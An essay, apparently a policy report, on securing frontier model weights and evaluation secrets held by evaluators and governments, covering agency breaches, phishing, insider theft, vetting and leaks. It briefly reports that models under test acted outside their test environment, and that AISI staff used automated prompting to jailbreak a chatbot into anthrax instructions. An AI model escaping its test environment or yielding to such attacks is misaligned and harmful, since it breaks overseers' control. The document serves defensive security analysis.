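Governments have some advantages over nonprofits in protecting a model: intelligence services that can warn them about spies, networks built for secret information, and laws against leaking. But government agencies have also lost many secrets belonging to others, and they attract hackers who might not target a nonprofit. How the two compare depends on whether they hold a test account, a confidential document or a copy of the weights.

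### What AISI and CAISI receive

The British and American institutes get models early and learn a good deal about their safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, in September 2025, Anthropic said it gives government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations the public can't use, and internal security information. The researchers also had early versions of the safeguards and data from the classifiers (the filters that spot dangerous requests), and looked for ways around the safeguards. AISI sometimes tests models without safeguards. In the tests that led to its July 2026 incident, it ran Mythos 5 with an internet connection and without Anthropic's cyber protections.

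The security information could be valuable to a criminal. A method for defeating a filter may fit on one page. Anyone with a customer account could use it until the developer fixed the fault, though it would not help anyone copy the weights.

AISI learns much less than METR's team at Anthropic about how developers build their models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, says AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Some describe their work as a government "tour of duty", so they may well go on to jobs in industry, but they would have fewer training secrets to take with them.

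CAISI's agreements allow it to test models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government has also renegotiated CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The public has little chance to examine these agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. AISI publishes more, but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

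### Where the tests run

At AISI's office on Parliament Square in London, the Times reporter watched four staff try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. This kind of test requires only API access. Public descriptions give little detail about the machines that store either institute's transcripts and keys, or how well they would withstand an attack by a foreign state.

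There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has held the weights of a closed model. AISI's enclave trial with Anthropic used GPT-2, which anyone can download. CAISI is more likely than AISI to need a closed model's weights at some point, for classified tests.

Neither institute could protect such a copy alone, so both would have to rely on other parts of government for most of their security. AISI has about 100 employees, more than three times CAISI's staff according to Transformer, so CAISI probably has about 30. RAND recommends a security team of about 100 for SL4, which would cost $30 million a year at an assumed $300,000 per person. That is twice CAISI's current funding of about $15 million and about a third of AISI's, which Transformer puts at almost six times CAISI's.

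### Intelligence agencies and national laboratories

The NSA leads the American scheme for testing models before release. Under the June 2026 executive order, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting officials including the head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to Ropes & Gray. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the NSA kept working with Anthropic after the defence secretary moved in March to remove the company from military workflows.

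The order promises developers protection against leaks, but Mondaq notes that it left the details, including safeguards for model weights and trade secrets, to be settled later. The administration reportedly finished its unpublished framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent organisations on the left and right have asked for its release. Until the framework is released, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA will query models through an API or hold copies, or what it would do with a copy after the test.

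The NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign computer networks, and a powerful model without cyber safeguards could help with that. A developer that gave the agency a copy for testing would have to trust it not to use the model in its own operations, and would find it hard to check whether it had.

The clearest case of a government site hosting a closed model is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. This means putting the model's weights on Venado in some form. The purpose was research rather than evaluation, but a laboratory that can host a model for research could also host one for a classified test.

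The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to assess whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters is dangerous, kept at a level of secrecy that let the company's engineers see it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter. A company can use government knowledge this way without handing over a model, but only the knowledge that officials are willing to share.

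### Why AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1

Until September 2026, AISI had unusually good access to Anthropic's most sensitive models. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI also tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review.

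Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not explain the decision to AISI, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The company's only public comment was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

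Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models before UK access* reports that the official also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

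LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. The policy can't have been a simple ban, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Perhaps US officials had already finished with that model.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone feared AISI would let the model be stolen. The US official was concerned about what the model could do to American computers, and AISI has said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. The decision is therefore not evidence of how good or bad AISI's security is.

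The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had more trouble getting access. Anthropic offered it Mythos in late May, but the two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The June order against foreign users delayed access further. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, objects that Anthropic and the Commerce Department spent 18 days privately negotiating a way out of that order. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, but not to Mythos 5.1.

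In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again get models before release. The institute was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

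### Powers to demand a model

AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements for access, but the EU can require it by law. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't show whether the developer is complying with the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

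Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" might stretch to cover them, but Article 78, on confidentiality, allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary. Casper and colleagues found that evaluators can run nearly every white-box test without a copy of the model, so the Commission would struggle to show that it needed one.

Article 78 also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, and to delete data once they no longer need it. It does not specify which attackers the security must stop. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a developer might have to give access to a private evaluator it would not have chosen. Those experts must keep the same secrets, but their networks may be no more secure than METR's.

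The strongest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. On request, developers would have to give the department materials that could include their code, training data and model weights. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

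The Energy Department would be a sensible choice of custodian, since it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. But if it used this power on every leading developer, it would hold several companies' most valuable models. A thief could then get them all from one place instead of breaking into each company separately, and a state might consider that worth an OC5 operation.

The text of *The FRONTIER Act* from Representative Trahan's office defines an assessment as a review, by a licensed private organisation, of a large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and risk reduction. An assessor could do much of this with documents and interviews. According to Transformer, a related draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI license and oversee such organisations. The government would then supervise the people with access but might not have deep access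 itself.

A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House science committee considered the bill in late June. Even with that money, CAISI would be far too small to store companies' models safely without help.

### How agencies have protected other people's secrets

Regulators already hold confidential information from thousands of companies, and hackers have reached some of it:

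| System | What the hackers could reach | Time before the agency noticed |
|---|---|---|
| EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, 2016 | Companies' unpublished financial results | About five months |
| CISA's chemical-security tool, 2024 | Chemical plants' security plans and weaknesses, and details of people vetted to work there | Up to three days |
| Email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, disclosed 2025 | Confidential information about banks' finances | About 20 months |

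The EDGAR hackers exploited a fault in a feature that let companies submit practice filings, some of which contained real figures. According to the SEC's complaint, traders working with the hackers made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of 157 earnings announcements. The SEC fixed the fault in October 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that anyone might have traded on the information.

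The intruders got into CISA's systems through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. Four days before the break-in began, CISA had issued an emergency order telling other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. CISA found no evidence that the intruders took any data, and said the data was encrypted and the intruders could not reach the keys. Encryption may therefore have limited the damage from the break-in.

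At the OCC, the hackers used an administrator's account to read officials' email. Bloomberg reported that they had access to about 150,000 messages from June 2023 until the agency discovered the breach in February 2025. It also reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back the information they sent the OCC electronically. AI developers could cut back what they share with AISI or CAISI overnight, but they would have less choice under a law that let the government demand their models.

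These cases are fairly good evidence about the risk to an AI institute's documents, because its test reports, lists of unfixed faults and correspondence with developers probably sit on office systems much like the OCC's. The cases are weaker evidence about the risk to model weights, which no sensible institute would keep in an email account or on a website built to receive files from the public.

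An intruder who stayed as long as the OCC's did could steal even a large model. Over 20 months, they could take a one-terabyte model by sending out 1.7 gigabytes a day, which takes just over two minutes at 100 megabits per second. RAND advises developers to strictly limit what their machines can send, and an agency that held weights would need the same limits because it might not notice an intruder in time.

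The table lists more known failures for agencies than for nonprofits partly because there are hundreds of American agencies, and they have to report major incidents to Congress. A nonprofit evaluator might be able to keep a breach quiet, or might never discover it. The table therefore doesn't show that agencies are worse at security.

### What governments have that nonprofits lack

A government institute can get help from people who know which foreign services are active and how they work. A former senior AI officer from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, served as AISI's interim director, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. If British intelligence learned that a foreign service was trying to recruit someone at AISI, it could probably act on the information without revealing its source, whereas METR would depend on the authorities choosing to warn it.

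Governments also have classified networks with no connection to the internet, which the hackers in the table could not have reached in the same way. Isolation does less to stop an insider. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a collection of hacking tools from an isolated network. The agency learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing them. An internal review estimated that he had taken up to 34 terabytes, enough for 34 copies of a one-terabyte model. The review also found that staff shared administrators' passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives.

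The extra criminal penalties for government staff are small. A US federal employee who improperly reveals a company's trade secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, under a law that doesn't apply to METR's staff. But anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign government can get up to 15 years under the Economic Espionage Act, whoever employs them. The law for federal employees might deter someone from talking to a former colleague at a rival company, but it would hardly matter to a spy already risking 15 years.

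These advantages probably make a government the better holder if someone outside the company must have a copy. Suppose that a classified government site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, compared with the 5% assumed earlier for an evaluator. Both figures are invented. If the developer's own chance is also 1%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%, compared with nearly 6% if the evaluator holds the copy. The government's copy would still double the developer's risk, whereas testing on the developer's machines, with an assumed 0.1% chance of loss, would leave the total at about 1.1%. The main reason to accept the higher risk of a government copy is to run a test whose questions are classified.

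## Staff vetting and foreign intelligence interest in evaluators

A foreign intelligence service could get an evaluator's secrets through the staff instead of breaking into the network. It could trick an employee into giving up a password, bribe or threaten someone already on the team, or get its own agent hired.

Evaluators mostly employ machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy specialists, many of whom have worked at an AI company or may do so later. University groups are staffed less formally. A professor might run an evaluation with two doctoral students and a summer visitor, and the university might employ only some of them.

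### Attacks on evaluators themselves

There is no public case of a foreign intelligence service pursuing a recognised evaluator. The closest public cases are two attacks on METR in 2026. In the second, according to METR (2026), the attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had accidentally left open to the internet. METR calls both attacks near-misses and doesn't say who was behind them. The thieves who stole its API key used up a large amount of credit on public models, which looks more like ordinary crime than espionage.

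The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring. Most evaluation organisations are only a few years old, and a friendly message on LinkedIn leaves no trace in their security logs. The person who received it might not recognise it as an approach, and an intelligence agency that did recognise it might not make it public. Most of the useful evidence therefore concerns people who do similar work.

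### Phishing of AI researchers and policy experts

In May 2024, hackers emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint, a security company, spotted the campaign and describes it in its *Security Brief*. The emails came from a free account, mentioned an AI tool and asked for help from "technical personnel". Anyone who opened the attachment saw a harmless document while the file installed a program that could record keystrokes and copy data.

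Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It had little evidence of who they were beyond traces of Chinese in the software and the software's earlier use by Chinese-speaking hackers, and it did not claim to know of a link to the Chinese state.

Two years later, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 targeted people who work on AI policy. The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts* reports that the campaign again targeted fewer than ten people, at a handful of organisations. In July 2026 some of them received emails that seemed to come from Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, inviting them to join an AI policy project. One recipient, Alex Engler, who runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found the message slightly odd, asked others in the field,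 and realised it was fake.

The group also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military's use of Claude, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. That trick might work better on an evaluator's staff, who regularly get real emails from Anthropic.

The first email was harmless. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to what looked like a shared document behind a fake Microsoft login window. The page forwarded whatever the target typed to Microsoft, which sent back a real request for a security code. When the target entered the code, the hackers copied the password and the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, so an ordinary two-step login offered no protection.

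The hardware-key login that METR requires would probably have stopped the theft. The same attack could still succeed against an employee's personal email or a professor's university account.

The evidence that China was behind TA419 is stronger than the evidence from 2024. Proofpoint relied on the group's malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The targets are the weakest evidence, since other governments also want to know about American AI policy. China has long denied cyberespionage. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, says the hackers were trying to get into the researchers' cloud accounts, which would hold emails and documents but almost certainly not a frontier model. Proofpoint saw the hackers as more interested in American policymaking than in technology theft alone.

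### Warnings to think tanks and universities

Governments have warned for years that foreign services target think tanks and universities. In December 2020 the FBI and CISA told American think tanks that sophisticated hackers were persistently trying to get into their networks. In June 2023 American and South Korean agencies warned that North Korean hackers were impersonating journalists and academics to get into such networks. The British government has blamed Russia's FSB for hacking the Institute for Statecraft, a small British think tank, in 2018, and later its founder's account. The hackers leaked documents from both. This is the best comparison for an evaluator, because a major intelligence service targeted a tiny organisation.

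Other approaches start with a job offer. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In April 2024 he and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre briefed the leaders of Britain's main research universities on foreign states' attempts to obtain their research. In November 2025 MI5 named two LinkedIn profiles that it said Chinese intelligence was using to recruit people with access to Parliament and government. The targets included economists and think-tank staff. China called the accusation a fabrication.

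Two court cases show how these approaches develop. In 2017 a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on LinkedIn. Mallory, who was in debt, sold him secret documents for $25,000. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He paid some of the people he found to write reports.

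AI researchers could easily mistake an approach like Yeo's for normal business, because consultancies and investors often pay experts for an hour's conversation. The Straits Times' *Think-tank claiming to be S'pore-based* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an organisation claiming to be Singaporean approached analysts through AI profiles.

The main evidence compares as follows:

| Date | Targets | Number | Who is blamed, and on what basis |
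|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | METR | One evaluator | Nobody |
| May 2024 | People connected to one AI organisation | Fewer than 10 | Chinese-speaking hackers; weak evidence, no proven state link |
| July 2026 | American AI policy experts | Fewer than 10 | China-aligned group; a security company's technical analysis |
| 2018 to 2021 | Institute for Statecraft and its founder | One think tank | Russia's FSB; formal British government statement |
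| Reported 2023 | People in Britain approached online | Over 20,000 | China; MI5's own count |
| November 2025 | People linked to Parliament, economists, think-tank staff | Not published | China; MI5 alert naming two profiles |

MI5's figure of 20,000 covers every kind of job, so it is little evidence about AI. The two phishing campaigns are more relevant but very small. Cyber Security News' *Iranian Threat Actors Leveraging AI-Crafted Emails* describes a similar campaign in 2025, in which Iranian hackers phished cybersecurity researchers and academics, though the trade site is a weak source. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* says that private contractors phished journalists and activists for the Chinese government. If contractors make such attacks cheap, an intelligence service can afford to target small organisations.

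Foreign intelligence services probably already take some interest in evaluators. Evaluators know which models are coming and how dangerous those models are, and some of them advise governments. But the evidence points towards theft of emails and test results rather than model weights, which most evaluators don't have.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he made a series of uploads of confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

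Evidence at his trial showed that he took more than 2,000 pages, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He does not seem to have taken any model weights.

By June 2022, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which his company said it had experience with Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, an intern swiped his badge so he would appear to be in the office.

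According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. Google did not notice any upload until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the material.

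Later that month Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began. Security cameras revealed the trick with the badge. Google discovered most of the theft because of what Ding did in public, although its own records already contained the evidence.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison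 and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000 for its losses. He was also fined $25,000 according to Mint, but $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

It is unclear how much damage Ding did. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that his lawyer argued some files marked "Confidential" should not have been, and compared the rest to a single piece of a puzzle. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though at sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen". Even if the theft was feeble, Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, did not notice it for a year and a half.

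Ding was not an evaluator, but his case offers three lessons for evaluators. A pre-hire check would probably have found nothing, because he began stealing three years after he was hired. A rule about nationality would also have missed much of the risk, since US export law stopped treating him as a foreign person once he had permanent residence. Giving him a company laptop did not prevent the theft either. Embedded evaluators also use the developer's laptops, so the developer needs to block uploads to personal accounts and watch for people copying a lot of text.

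### What evaluators and universities check

METR carries out background and reference checks when it hires. Its public account of its security doesn't describe what the background check covers, and doesn't mention finances, foreign ties, or repeating the check after someone joins. METR may do more than it publishes, and an evaluator has some reason to keep spies from learning what it looks for.

Even a thorough commercial background check can fail if the candidate uses someone else's identity. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise phishing, hired a remote software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, and his new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. KnowBe4 noticed the same day and says it lost no data. North Korea places such workers mainly to earn money,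 but an evaluator that hires remote contractors could make the same mistake. Checking new staff's identity documents in person would make this kind of impersonation harder.

The law limits how employers can vet candidates. In the United States, an employer needs a candidate's written permission to buy a report on them from a screening company, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Most private employers can't use lie detectors. California, where METR is based, generally forbids questions about criminal convictions until the employer has made a conditional offer. It also restricts credit checks, except for jobs that involve valuable trade secrets, so an evaluator could probably check the credit of researchers who see unreleased models.

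Questions about foreign ties carry the most legal risk. American employers generally can't reject someone because of national origin, and usually can't require citizenship unless a law or government contract does. Britain also forbids discrimination by nationality or ethnic origin. But an evaluator can ask everyone whether they have another job, own shares in an AI company, or receive money from any government or competitor. Ding would have had to lie about having another job, which would at least have given Google grounds to dismiss him.

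Universities check some people carefully and others hardly at all. American researchers who apply for federal grants must disclose foreign jobs and funding, and must not belong to what the government calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run research security programmes. These rules mainly cover senior people on federal grants, so a doctoral student who tests a model with a charity's money may fall outside them.

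Foreign visitors usually go through visa checks, which screen for links to terrorism or foreign militaries but aren't designed to establish whether somebody can be trusted with a company's secrets. Britain also requires many foreign researchers to get government approval through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they work on sensitive technology. Citizens of about 40 countries, including the United States and the EU's members, are exempt. The approval concerns a particular project, so it may reveal nothing about the researcher's activities outside that project.

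A visitor without an account can still pose a security risk. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable containing a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. A guest could leave one among an office's spare cables and wait for somebody to use it.

The following table sets METR's published practice beside that of a typical American university group, and adds measures that the law would allow:

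| Stage | METR | University group | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Background and reference checks | Academic references; criminal checks for many employees, but often not for students or visitors | Credit checks for sensitive jobs; questions for everyone about outside work and funding |
| First weeks | Individual confidentiality training | Security training, mainly for people on federal grants | Practice in recognising fake recruiters |
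| During the job | Periodic reviews of who can reach what | Declarations of outside work, mainly from senior staff | Yearly declarations and, with consent, repeat checks |
| Leaving | Removal of access, with reviews to catch mistakes | Varies by department | A search of recent downloads; a reminder of continuing duties |

Hurel and colleagues assign developers and evaluators joint responsibility for screening evaluators' staff, but don't specify what the screening should include. Without an agreement, each side could assume that the other has checked someone.

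### What the checks miss

Financial vulnerability is the easiest kind to address. Mallory's debts made him easier to recruit, and a credit check might have revealed them. But a credit check would not identify a researcher who wants to become rich, and many people with student loans would never sell a secret. An evaluator could reduce the temptation more directly by offering confidential help to staff in financial trouble, which would also make them more likely to disclose it.

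A check at hiring also becomes less informative every year, as people divorce, start companies or come to resent their employer. The US government now continuously checks official records on people with security clearances, but an evaluator can't see most of those records. It could ask staff for a new declaration each year, and again before giving somebody access to a much more sensitive model. Colleagues might notice a problem before it appears in any database, but that helps only if they know whom to tell and trust that person to be fair.

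People who are about to leave need extra attention. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and developers to share responsibility for termination checklists and for finding unused evaluation accounts. Universities can easily overlook old accounts and permissions, because a student may keep an email address and informal access to the group's files for months after graduating. Accounts that expire automatically would reduce the problem.

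People moving between evaluators and developers is harder to manage because the field depends on it. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led a paper on monitoring models' reasoning. By October 2026 both had worked at OpenAI and lost their jobs there. Someone who moves from an evaluator to a developer may already know how a rival's safeguards fail. Such moves are not improper, and evaluators also benefit from hiring people who know how AI companies work.

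An evaluator in California can do little to stop an employee from leaving for a competitor, because state law makes almost all non-compete agreements unenforceable. British courts enforce some, if they are short and reasonable. It is therefore easier for a developer to impose a cooling-off period, by refusing to admit an evaluator's employee who worked for a rival developer in the past year. This doesn't prevent that person from taking any job. They still have a duty to keep the rival's secrets, though it is hard to tell whether they do.

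### The case against stricter vetting

Stricter vetting would harm many innocent people for each spy it caught. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 spies for a foreign intelligence service, and that a check identifies 80% of these spies but also wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. Among 10,000 applicants, the check would flag eight spies and about 500 innocent people. Someone who failed would have a 1.6% chance of being a spy.

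Concentrating on applicants from one country doesn't solve this. If they were five times as likely to be agents, one who failed the check would still have only about a 7% chance of being an agent. These figures are invented, but because spies are rare, any check with a few per cent of false alarms would give a similar result. A failed check is therefore a poor reason to end somebody's career, though it does justify asking more questions.

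The US Justice Department's China Initiative showed how much harm a campaign of suspicion can do. The department started it in 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, but also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to China. According to a database MIT Technology Review published in 2021, nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Some of those not convicted were hackers in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But prosecutors also dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

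The department ended the initiative in 2022. Its head of national security said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had felt pressure to leave the country.

AI evaluation could hardly manage without Chinese researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. An evaluator that quietly avoided hiring Chinese researchers would lose many of the best candidates and probably break the law. A foreign intelligence service could still recruit an American employee who was in debt.

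Supporters of stricter vetting can fairly reply that some staff face pressures that others do not. Chinese law requires citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and an officer might threaten an employee's parents in China. An evaluator that ignored this would leave that employee to face the threat alone. It would do better to tell all staff that such threats happen, and to give them someone they can turn to without being treated as suspects.

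Limiting access by task, as METR already does with unreleased models, offers a good deal of protection without judging anyone by origin. If six of an evaluator's 50 staff need to see raw reasoning from a model without safeguards, the evaluator could run deeper checks on only those six, whatever their nationality. A visiting student could write test questions or analyse published results without access to secrets. Limiting access also protects employees from coercion, because spies have less reason to threaten someone who cannot get the secrets they want.

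Dividing access by task will hide discrimination instead of preventing it if managers respond to deeper checks by never assigning Chinese colleagues to sensitive work. An evaluator could guard against this by writing down what each task requires, recording who is refused and why, and letting people appeal to someone outside the team. A few of its researchers would still know a great deal, so it would also have to limit what even they can copy.

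## What security incidents involving outsiders have shown

No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights through an evaluator. Outsiders have leaked weights, but only after a developer gave them copies for research or business. In other incidents, outsiders used a model without permission, or a model under test attacked real organisations.

| Incident | Harm | What the outsiders had | Time before discovery |
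|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Leak of weights | Full copies | The files appeared in public |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Leak of weights | A compressed copy | The file appeared in public |
| METR's stolen API key, 2026 | Misuse of access | Queries to public models | About three weeks |
| Contractors' use of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Misuse of access | Queries to a restricted model | Several weeks |
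| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Models acting outside their test environment | Queries to models with reduced safeguards | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | Models acting outside their test environment | Queries to models with reduced safeguards | Three days |

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet. Google took 19 months to find most of Linwei Ding's uploads, and an American bank regulator took about 20 months to notice hackers in its email. The victim may also keep quiet. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, and it exempts those reports from public records requests.

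The lack of public reports of weights being stolen through an evaluator is probably weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, the chance of such a theft having happened was 10%. If there were a 90% chance that a theft would become public, the lack of reports would lower that figure to about 1%. If there were only a 20% chance, it would fall to about 8%. These figures are invented, but the second case seems closer to reality. A better reason to think such thefts are rare is that most evaluators don't have the weights.

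### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to academics and to researchers in government, civil society and industry. Meta reviewed each application and sent approved applicants a link to the files. A week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had them. Nobody has publicly established who posted the files, or whether Meta had approved that person.

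Copying the model took no special skill. The largest version has 65 billion parameters, which fill about 130 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download it in under three hours. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so the leak probably did the company little commercial harm. A similar leak would do much more harm to a company that sells access to its best model.

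Meta wanted researchers to study faults such as bias, toxic language and false statements, which is close to the purpose of outside evaluation. But each approved researcher could keep a full copy of the model on a machine that Meta did not control, whereas METR usually queries a model on the developer's servers.

Meta also dealt with far more people. By July it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, including those it refused. If it approved 1,000 people, and each had a 99.9% chance of not sharing the files, the chance that at least one would share them was 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For six equally trustworthy people, it would be 0.6%. The LLaMA leak is therefore a good reason not to give copies to a large group, but a poor reason to stop a small team from querying a model.

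A leak in January 2024 is closer to what might happen if an evaluator held a copy of a model. An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model, and it worked well enough for people to want it, which supports RAND's warning about compressed copies. Mistral had added a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leaked copy to its source.

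### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

Developers hire many contractors through outside vendors to rate models' answers and write training examples. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They were using models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the case in August. According to The Next Web, the report says that the contractors' route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. That response was impressively fast, but it began only after somebody tipped off the company, so an intruder whom nobody reported could have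 continued.

Anthropic says that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. This is plausible for people who had only an API key, but it is the company's own finding. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

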